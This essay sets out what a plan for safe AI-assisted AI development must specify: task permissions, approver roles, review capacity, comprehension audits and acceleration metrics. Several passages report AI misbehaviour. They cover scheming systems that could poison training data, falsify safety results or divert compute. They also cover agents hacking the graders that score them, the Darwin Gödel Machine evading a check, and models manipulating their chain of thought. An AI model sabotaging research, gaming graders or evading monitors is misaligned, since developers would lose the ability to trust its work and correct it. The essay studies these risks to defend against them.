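# What a plan for safe AI self-improvement needs to specify

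## How AI systems help build their successors, and what can go wrong

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1966 and called its extreme form an "intelligence explosion". It remained a thought experiment for decades, but parts of it are now daily practice at frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Two of them, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), reported in 2026 that their models do a growing share of the research and engineering needed to build the next ones.

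A company that uses AI to help build its next models needs a written plan that states what work AI may do, who approves that work, how the company measures how much AI speeds up development, which tests a new model must pass, when work stops, and who is accountable for the decisions. Anyone writing or judging such a plan first needs to know which parts of building a model already involve AI.

### How developers make a frontier model

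The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed the data through a neural network, a web of connections whose strengths (the "weights") the training software adjusts whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not especially suited to any job.

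In post-training, developers make the base model fit for its intended use. They train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with other software, including "scaffolding" that lets it plan and act over many steps as an agent, and they deploy, monitor and update the resulting system. A developer can deploy a system only to its own staff, without releasing it publicly.

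AI systems now help with nearly all of this. Models generate synthetic training data, and developers can train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning, a model often does the grading. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explains that developers reward a model for following a written specification of good behaviour, and that the evaluator is usually another AI system. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents also write the research code, troubleshoot the infrastructure and monitor training runs, while people still set priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged.

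### When tool use becomes a loop

None of that is a self-improvement loop yet. Programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers without losing control of the process.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rates how far each is automated on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, nobody uses AI for the task. At 2, AI speeds up parts of it while a person directs the work. At 4, AI completes most of it from a high-level request, and at 5, people have little or no involvement. These ratings do not show whether the automation compounds. It compounds only if the new model is better at research than the old one and that advantage causes the model after it to arrive sooner or be more capable.

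Whether this happens depends heavily on the work that AI has not sped up. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time needed to produce a model, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The whole project then goes only about 2.2 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. At Anthropic, human code review already became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of the code. The loop continues only if each new model also reduces the delays its predecessor left, whether in choosing experiments, interpreting results or waiting for chips.

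*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers and makes a related distinction. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the mechanism that improves it. The paper separately considers who validates each improvement: a person who reviews every change, a person who audits the outcomes of an automatic check, or nobody. Nearly all the published work is bounded and has a person auditing the outcomes of an automatic check.

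The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. In June 2026 Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a process that had already begun. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns a process that no longer involves people and the second concerns one that still does. People writing a plan need to prepare for the second, because a plan that takes effect only at full autonomy would start after the people who were supposed to apply it had left the process.

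### Three dangers

The most obvious danger is that AI development moves faster than people can check it. If agents produce changes faster than engineers can read them, a company can let unread changes pile up, read less carefully, or have another model do the reading. Competition makes the first option hard to choose. Safety researchers also need time, because a technique that worked on one model has to be tested again on the next, and so do governments, which have to notice a new capability and prepare for it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call this "adaptation lag" and think it arguably exists already. Pachocki, whose company is among those advancing AI fastest, warns that progress in alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

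A model can also pass a flaw to its successor without anything resembling intent. If a slightly biased model writes the training data or grades the answers, its successor learns from material that carries the bias, and a grader with the same bias will not mark it as an error. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and note that researchers have already observed it at small scale. Anthropic similarly worries that the rare misbehaviour of its current models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

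An AI system could also undermine this research deliberately. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "scheming" for systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not want. A company could unknowingly put such a system to work on its research. According to Clymer and colleagues, the system could then plant dangerous knowledge or goals in synthetic data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, insert bugs that delay the work, or, as a grader, fail to report another model's harmful behaviour. It could also divert computing power meant for experiments to research of its own. This was largely conjecture in 2025, but it is less so after the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. That incident was not sabotage of a successor,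 but it did show agents tampering with the measurement of their own work.

Tampered measurement matters more as AI produces more of the evidence that a model is safe. A person who signs off on a new model may be relying on tests that an agent wrote, a log that an agent summarised and scores that a model assigned. If the current model helped to certify its successor, and an earlier model helped to certify the current one, confidence in the newest model rests on a chain of verdicts, and a blind spot common to all of them would not show up in the results. Chen and colleagues rank the available checks, from strong ones such as formal proof checkers to weak ones such as a model's assessment of itself, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is most reliable where the check is strongest. Software can verify that a program passes its tests, but safety also depends on a model's intentions, for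 which no proof checker exists.

Developers have relied instead on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. The company has to supervise those messages, which gives a model an incentive to make what it writes look good. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

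### Why checks at release come too late

Companies' main tool for managing such risks is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. A framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, describes how the company tests for them and states which safeguards are required when a model has them. By April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all published policies that covered risks from autonomous AI improvement.

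Checking a model at public release made sense when the feared harm came from customers, such as someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. In self-improvement, the risky use happens before release, inside the organisation that developed the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within that organisation. The system is already in productive use, so it is past development, but customers have no access to it. Some models are deployed internally before release, and others may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally first.

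A test just before release therefore comes after months in which the model may already have shaped its successor. The test may also cover the wrong configuration. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. The public version cannot do any of this on the company's servers. Internal systems change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers require, so there is no obvious time to test them. Internal systems also get no outside scrutiny from user complaints, independent researchers or the press. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where a company submits its trial protocols to the regulator before it begins.

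In April 2025, Stix and colleagues asked companies to extend their frameworks to internal use, to test models for scheming before staff start using them, and to set rules on who may use them and for what.

### From a red line to a minimum plan

Calls to limit self-improvement predate these proposals. On March 10 and 11, 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI should be able to replicate or upgrade itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Its signatories included Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red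 Lines'*.

The principle is clear, but a rule requiring human approval and assistance is very easy to satisfy. Agents could design a training run, write its code and draft the case for its safety, and a tired manager could then approve it without anyone having checked the work. That would meet the requirement for human approval, and arguably the one for assistance.

Clymer and colleagues set out to close that gap. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking, and its authors work at institutions that include Redwood Research, the Safe AI Forum, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Lab. They recommend four measures:

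1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them and assure their safety, even as agents take over the processes. This is the answer to sabotage, because staff who cannot follow a process cannot notice that something has corrupted its data or faked its results. They should not let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.
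2. Developers should have robust tools for detecting agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Agents need access to chips to do research at all, and the same chips could run hidden research or extra copies of the agent. The tools have to withstand a model that is trying to defeat them.
3. Developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. The reason is adaptation lag. At the time of writing, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to follow the ones in internal use.
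4. Developers should have security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers and insiders from stealing their critical software, and to stop a model from copying itself out. A stolen model that can improve itself grows more dangerous after the theft, and the thief needs no talented research staff.

The first two measures are due by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. The paper says a lab has reached that point when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies a lab's output by *u*, giving it up removes a fraction 1 − 1/*u* of that output. Losing half the staff removes roughly half, so the two losses are equal at about *u* = 2. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of Anthropic's research teams estimated the multiple at around four, which the company thinks is somewhat high.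 Even half that estimate would have put Anthropic at the threshold.

The other two measures are due before agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues allow that AI may never reach this second threshold, and they propose no metric for it. They describe both thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action.

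That last choice limits how much the paper can help a company. The paper tells a developer what to have in place, including a response plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. But it does not settle who must approve a training run, on what evidence, or which finding halts the research as a whole. The paper accurately calls its measures a bare minimum. It also warns that most of the practices would take more than two years to prepare, counting from April 2025, so by that estimate they would not be ready yet.

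### Doubts about a runaway loop

How much of this matters depends partly on whether the self-improvement loop takes off. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about this. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

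Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. They agreed on little else. Researchers at frontier companies tended to see a clear path of incremental gains, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Sixteen interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven cited limits on computing power, and five cited limits on data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas about what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One argued that valuable ideas are rare exceptions, and that machine learning tends to capture what is typical in its data.

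They split over remedies too. Some favoured red lines; others objected that a threshold precise enough to enforce drifts away from the danger it stands for, and that a line drawn too early blocks useful work. Almost all supported transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on deployment, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and four expected public release. (The abstract has a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.)

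The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues recruited many participants through papers and workshops on self-improvement, which favours people who take the idea seriously. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Participants from companies and universities may be split because company staff have seen the recent progress up close, or because their employers gain when investors believe in it.

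Some research supports the sceptics. Chen and colleagues review theoretical results suggesting that a system training only on its own output, with no outside signal, degrades instead of improving rapidly. They also describe an economic study of four leading labs that examined whether research labour can substitute for computing power. If it can, a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress on the chips a lab already has. If it can't, faster progress would require more chips. One version of the study's model suggested that labour can substitute for computing power, but another version, which accounted for the scale of the largest training runs, suggested that it can't.

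Anthropic took up the same doubts in its June 2026 warning and described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which the company thinks is unlikely. In the second, which it believes is where things are heading, efficiency gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on computing power alone. The outcome depends largely on how good AI systems' research judgment becomes, and Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. The company asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

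The warning also said that the world should have the option of slowing down, and critics doubted the motive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, noted that it came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine. The suspicion is fair, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own records. But it matters less for planning than it may seem, because none of the limits that Chen and colleagues collected rules out the middle future, in which gains compound under human direction. That future is enough to produce an overloaded reviewer, an inherited flaw or a safety case written largely by AI. As for the last future, OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach it safely.

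## Which research work AI may do, and which decisions people keep

A developer that wants people to stay in charge of AI research has to write down which decisions people keep. "Human oversight" is too vague, since it could mean that an engineer reads every line of code or that a manager glances at a dashboard once a week. The scope of a plan is a list of the steps in building a model that specifies, for each step, whether AI may do it alone, a person must review the result, or a person must approve it beforehand.

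Review catches a mistake after an agent has made it, which is enough if someone can easily undo the mistake. Prior approval suits actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as a two-month training run.

### Telling routine development from the loop

A plan needs a way to separate ordinary work from work that feeds the self-improvement loop. If strict rules applied to every use of AI, including autocomplete and meeting notes, staff would soon ignore them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

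The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system making itself meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then making further improvements. An agent that fixes the company's billing software does neither. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a coding agent that changes its own tools, prompts and workflow, which is harder to classify. This is recursive only if the changes make the agent better at the next round of changing itself.

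The second part of the definition is hard to apply because, when an engineer has to classify a change, nobody knows yet whether the successor will use it to improve itself further. A plan can instead apply the stricter rules to any change that affects how a successor model is trained, graded, tested or monitored. The engineer can tell at once whether a change does that. Jackson's word "configurations" is also helpful, because a model in a chat window poses much less risk than the same model with permission to edit training code and start runs.

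虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a commentary on the same site, proposes a ladder of five levels:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed target needs isolation and logs.
3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure need limited access to resources and compulsory outside tests.
4. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audits.
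5. Full self-improvement without supervision is forbidden in principle.

The commentary also recommends that developers split up the loop so that no single system carries out every step, and that people approve all major changes. The ladder is easy to understand, but it sorts whole systems. The same frontier model may tidy a spreadsheet and redesign an experiment, so rules inside a company work better if they apply to tasks.

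### Epoch AI's scale of automation

Epoch AI built its task list because the standard American catalogue of occupations, O\*NET, was too coarse. Of the roughly 1,000 jobs in O\*NET, the closest to a frontier researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch's list has six categories, which Envisioning's summary lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch split a task in two wherever AI might automate the halves at very different times. It made finer distinctions between decisions that need research taste, such as whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

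The full scale is as follows:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
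| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| 5 (autonomous) | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from 3 to 4 matters most for oversight, because someone who joins the pieces has to know roughly what they are, but someone who only approves the output may not. In August 2026 Anthropic rated Claude at "leads" for 26% of the company's research and development, and at "collaborates" or higher for more than 90%. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the definition of "leads" doesn't require the supervisor to understand the work.

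Figures from Google DeepMind have the same gap. By September 2026 AI was the main author of 91.3% of the company's code changes, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Only 11.9% of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning a person gave the agent fewer than three rounds of instructions. The article cites the remaining 88.1% as proof that people still direct the work. That may be true, but a person can tell an agent three times that its code failed and to try again, without reading any of the code.

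Epoch calls its ratings subjective and warns that AI may come to make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. The scale also leaves out how much harm a mistake could do. A developer can use the scale to set a ceiling for each task, but it has to base those ceilings on that harm. AI can write the weekly newsletter at level 5 without much harm, while level 4 may already be too high for work on the software that grades a successor.

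### A table of permissions

The table below sets out one possible division of the work. It is an illustration, not any company's policy.

| Step | AI may do alone | A person reviews | A person approves beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Prototypes and internal tools in an isolated environment | Changes to shared research code | Changes to code for training, grading, monitoring or access control |
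| Running experiments | Small runs on an approved topic, within a fixed chip budget | Conclusions that other teams will rely on | Runs over budget, with internet access, or on models without safeguards |
| Generating training data | Drafting and filtering examples | Random samples, and the instructions that produced them | Adding a new kind of data to a successor's training |
| Designing graders and rewards | Suggesting test cases and hunting for loopholes | Cases where the grader and human scorers disagree | Any new or altered grader that trains or tests a successor |
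| Choosing research directions | Surveying results and suggesting ideas | The queue of small experiments | New research programmes and large shifts of chips or staff |
| Launching large runs | Preparing settings, cost estimates and trial runs | Logs and anomalies during the run | The start, any increase in scale, and a restart after an unexplained fault |
| Judging safety | Running tests, searching transcripts, drafting reports | The design of the tests and the raw transcripts | The verdict, including whether a new model may join the research |

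The row on experiments is close to what companies already do. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, under human direction. A chip budget keeps this work within bounds if it limits total use. If it limits only each run, an agent could split one large run into forty small ones, even without intending to evade the rule.

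Training data and graders get stricter treatment because their flaws end up in the successor. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the business that supplies much of this material. Data companies hire experts, such as private-equity specialists, to design simulated offices with spreadsheets, a task and criteria for success, and labs buy thousands of these environments. AI agents now help with this work, including by interviewing the experts. If the agents also write the criteria, a model is helping to define what counts as good work for its successor.

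Agents also cheat graders they can see. The website Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that rewrites its own code, got around a check for made-up answers. Huxiu adds that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions do. So no agent should be able to edit the grader that scores its work or read the hidden tests.

The choice of research direction is the hardest decision to keep with people. An agent that surveys the results, proposes twenty ideas and ranks them has made most of the decision, even if a person then picks the top one. One remedy is for the researcher to write down a preferred direction before seeing the ranking. This is a bit artificial, but it records whether people still have ideas of their own.

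Any step that isn't in the table should need prior approval until someone adds it. Agents will find kinds of work that the plan's writers did not think of, and without this rule, that work would be permitted by default.

### The people a plan has to name

An approval means little unless the plan says who gives it and what that person must know. Four roles cover most cases.

The *responsible researcher* understands the change and can explain what it does, why the team made it and how it might fail. Bodkin and colleagues assign this responsibility to whoever directed the work and accepted its results, no matter how much of the work AI did.

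The *approver* is someone else, with authority over the chips or code involved. The approver signs each approval and records the reason for it. The plan caps the number of approvals per day, because without a cap, an approver in a busy week will approve requests without properly reviewing them.

The *safety reviewer* can veto a change, a run or the use of a new model in the research. The reviewer should not report to the manager whose deadline is at stake, and only a named senior officer should be able to overrule a veto, in writing. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes a good test of such authority, which is whether it still holds after the company misses a revenue target. The duties of directors and officers in such a dispute belong in the plan's section on accountability.

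The *person on call* receives alerts from automatic monitoring, day and night, and may stop agents or freeze a run without asking anyone. The role grows more important as companies move to managing by exception, in which people step in only when something looks wrong. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on its third step, "pushing toward" the fourth. On the fourth step, Claude itself starts most of the agents, and people watch for exceptions across hundreds or thousands of them. The person on call then needs to know which runs can stop safely and which would lose a month of work, because someone who doesn't know this will hesitate when a run needs to be stopped.

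One person may fill different roles on different days, but never two of them for the same change.

### When agents produce more than people can read

Suppose a developer has 100 reviewers who each read 20 changes a day, which leaves only 24 minutes per change even in an eight-hour day with no meetings. Together they read 2,000 changes a day. If agents and engineers produce 10,000, people read only a fifth of them, and the plan has to specify which ones.

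If reviewers read a random fifth of the changes, any particular dangerous change has an 80% chance of going unread. Sorting the changes by consequence works better. If 1,200 of the 10,000 daily changes touch training, grading, monitoring or access control, reviewers can read all of those and use their remaining 800 readings to sample about 9% of the other 8,800. A single bad change among those 8,800 would still probably go unread, but if 1% of them had a serious defect, reviewers would find about eight a day, enough to show a problem with the sorting or the agents. Fixed rules about which files a change touches should determine the sorting, since an agent that labels its own changes "low risk" can decide what people read.

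If output doubles with the same mix of changes, there will be 2,400 sensitive changes a day, and reviewers won't be able to read even those. The plan needs a rule for this situation, and the safest is that sensitive changes wait for review. Review capacity then limits how fast agents may alter the training process. Without such a rule, agents are usually allowed to exceed that limit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a more cautious 1.46-fold increase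 to AI, based on comparing developers with themselves before and after they adopted the tools, and with colleagues in the same months.

Human review did not keep pace with pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment held at about half.

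The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues see as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reversals miss many defects and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the figure. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary for business software, because customers complain when a feature fails. But a subtle bias in a successor's training data produces no complaint, and a grader that rewards the wrong thing can raise scores. The mid-sized company in the study sells customer-support software and is not an AI lab, so its flat reversal rate is weak evidence that a lab could safely reduce its own review.

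Open-source projects show similar pressure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only about 16% had a recorded review by a person, though maintainers may read changes without leaving a trace. Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. From early 2024 to June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for changes without it, so the strain on attention has reached human-written code as well. The share of ordinary changes that received a formal review held up much better, at around 80% where no AI use was detectable.

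### Testing whether the approver understands

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a change to test whether they understood it, much as in a thesis defence. Counting reviews cannot establish this. As evidence that such audits are needed, the paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

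The unit of an audit is a "contribution", a piece of work with a purpose, such as a new dataset, a changed training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. It may consist of hundreds of code changes. This makes the numbers in the last example more manageable, because people can understand what 300 related changes do together without reading each one.

An audit programme has six stages. Auditors first learn the company's systems and methods, then follow its work, watching for signs of fading attention such as fewer comments or shorter inspections. They pick contributions to audit, partly at random and partly where something looks wrong. They prepare in private, then call the contributors to a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers, and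 they must say if they learned something only after the work was finished. Appeals and repairs follow the report, and the last stage is a periodic review of trends across the company.

At least one contributor must be able to properly answer every question about the architecture, the behaviour of the code and the research process. For findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field knows, since no team could meet that requirement.

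Auditors judge whether a team understands its system, not whether its decisions were wise. The paper gives two fictional examples, which Claude Fable drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it understands the system, including the part it put off. In the other, a team explains its architecture well but fails on a follow-up question.

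| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, perhaps with optional advice |
| Conditional pass | The responsible manager must fix a lesser gap by a deadline |
| Failure | Every release that depends on the contribution stops, including internal use, until auditors verify a repair |
| Unable to assess | The same hold as for a failure, until the meeting takes place |

Limits stay in force during an appeal. After repeated failures, or a single failure that affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must roll back what it released. Individuals face no discipline, which gives them less reason to bluff. Under the design, if the only expert on an important system leaves, the team must regain the knowledge within about two months or stop building on that system.

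The number of audits needed depends on how common failure is. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming failures are independent. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits at a 10% failure rate and 90 at 5%. The method is meant to detect when understanding has decayed across a company, and 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly miss one sabotaged dataset.

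The largest weakness is that nobody has tried these audits at a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature and propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with no power to stop anything. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. If they found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, there might be none, or the audit might be unable to detect them. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and most depend on the labs for access or income.

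### Formality and cost

Critics of mandatory approval can cite all of this. If half of a company's changes are already approved without comment, a plan that requires more approvals will lead to more approvals without comment. Approval would then do harm, because it would let the company present unread work as supervised.

The objection is strong against requiring approval for every change, but much weaker against requiring it for a few decisions. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so an afternoon spent questioning its recipe adds very little. A company can also check whether its approvers are paying attention. It can count how often they refuse or ask for changes, and it can slip known faults into the queue and see who catches them. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related drill, "oversight red-teaming", in which a developer directs an AI system to subvert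 its research and checks whether the oversight systems notice. If an approver has not refused anything in six months, the proposals may all have been good, but somebody should check that the approver is reviewing them carefully.

AI can do some of the reviewing, and it reads faster than people, but it does not reliably reduce their workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Bots also submitted more and larger changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. An AI reviewer also adds little if it shares the author's blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues would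 accept AI review in place of human understanding only with a strong argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe. That standard seems right, since even the groups that openly pursue fully automated research concede that making it safe is an unsolved problem.

The objection that audits take too much time is harder to answer. The pilot would take about 150 hours of lab staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, not counting training and access. At the same rate, the 90 audits a quarter needed to catch a 5% failure rate would occupy about eight full-time auditors. A frontier developer can easily afford their salaries, if it can find the people. Delay is the bigger problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that its core plan is to close the self-improvement loop and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. On the same reading,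 Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if no other lab does, but wants other measures for slowing down to bind the whole industry. A company with that strategy has a commercial reason to shorten every approval. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could weaken their audits, and consider external mandates on all competing labs the strongest protection.

In its November 2026 prospectus, Anthropic said it was considering mandatory human approval for some research decisions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a warning from the amended filing that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, and that people may find these processes hard to understand and control. If Anthropic introduces the approval rule only after that happens, people will be approving work they can no longer understand.

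## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development

Anthropic can introduce its approval rule in time only if it knows how quickly Claude is taking over the work. Any developer's plan therefore has to state what the company measures, who collects the figures and how often. Four quantities matter, and people often treat them as one:

- the *share of work* AI does, such as the fraction of research tasks it leads
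- researchers' *productivity*, meaning how much more a person gets done with AI than without it
- the *rate of capability progress*, or how quickly successive models improve
- the *state of human oversight*, meaning how much of the work people still understand and can correct

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work that goes into a new model and does it ten times faster, while the rest goes at its old speed. By Amdahl's law, the whole project goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3, times faster. A company could therefore accurately report a tenfold gain on 90% of the work, even though the speed-up for the whole model is only about half that. The remaining tenth of the work would now take up more than half of the schedule. If it consists mostly of people checking things, halving the checking would raise the overall speed-up to about 7.1 times. That increase would come from reduced oversight,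 which only a separate measure of oversight would reveal.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that together touch on all four quantities. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI can narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free up researchers' time, but it can also widen the gap by producing more work to check while fewer people know the code well.

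| Metric | Who can collect it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Companies and outside testers | Tests of anything besides software engineering, especially safety research |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies, at considerable cost | A wider range of tasks |
| Share of planted sabotage that oversight systems catch | Companies | Tests built around each company's own systems |
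| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers, who already run them | Realistic research settings |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Companies and outside researchers | Calculations from existing data |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies, with surveys that outsiders can design | Good questions and a regular schedule |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | A list of the decisions that count |
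| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with software that outsiders can write | The software, and protection of staff privacy |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Companies, with the most effort | A way to label and track AI's output |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | A definition, and tools for detection |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Someone to compile the data |
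| Division of computing power among activities | Companies, governments, or outsiders by estimate | A system for classifying use |
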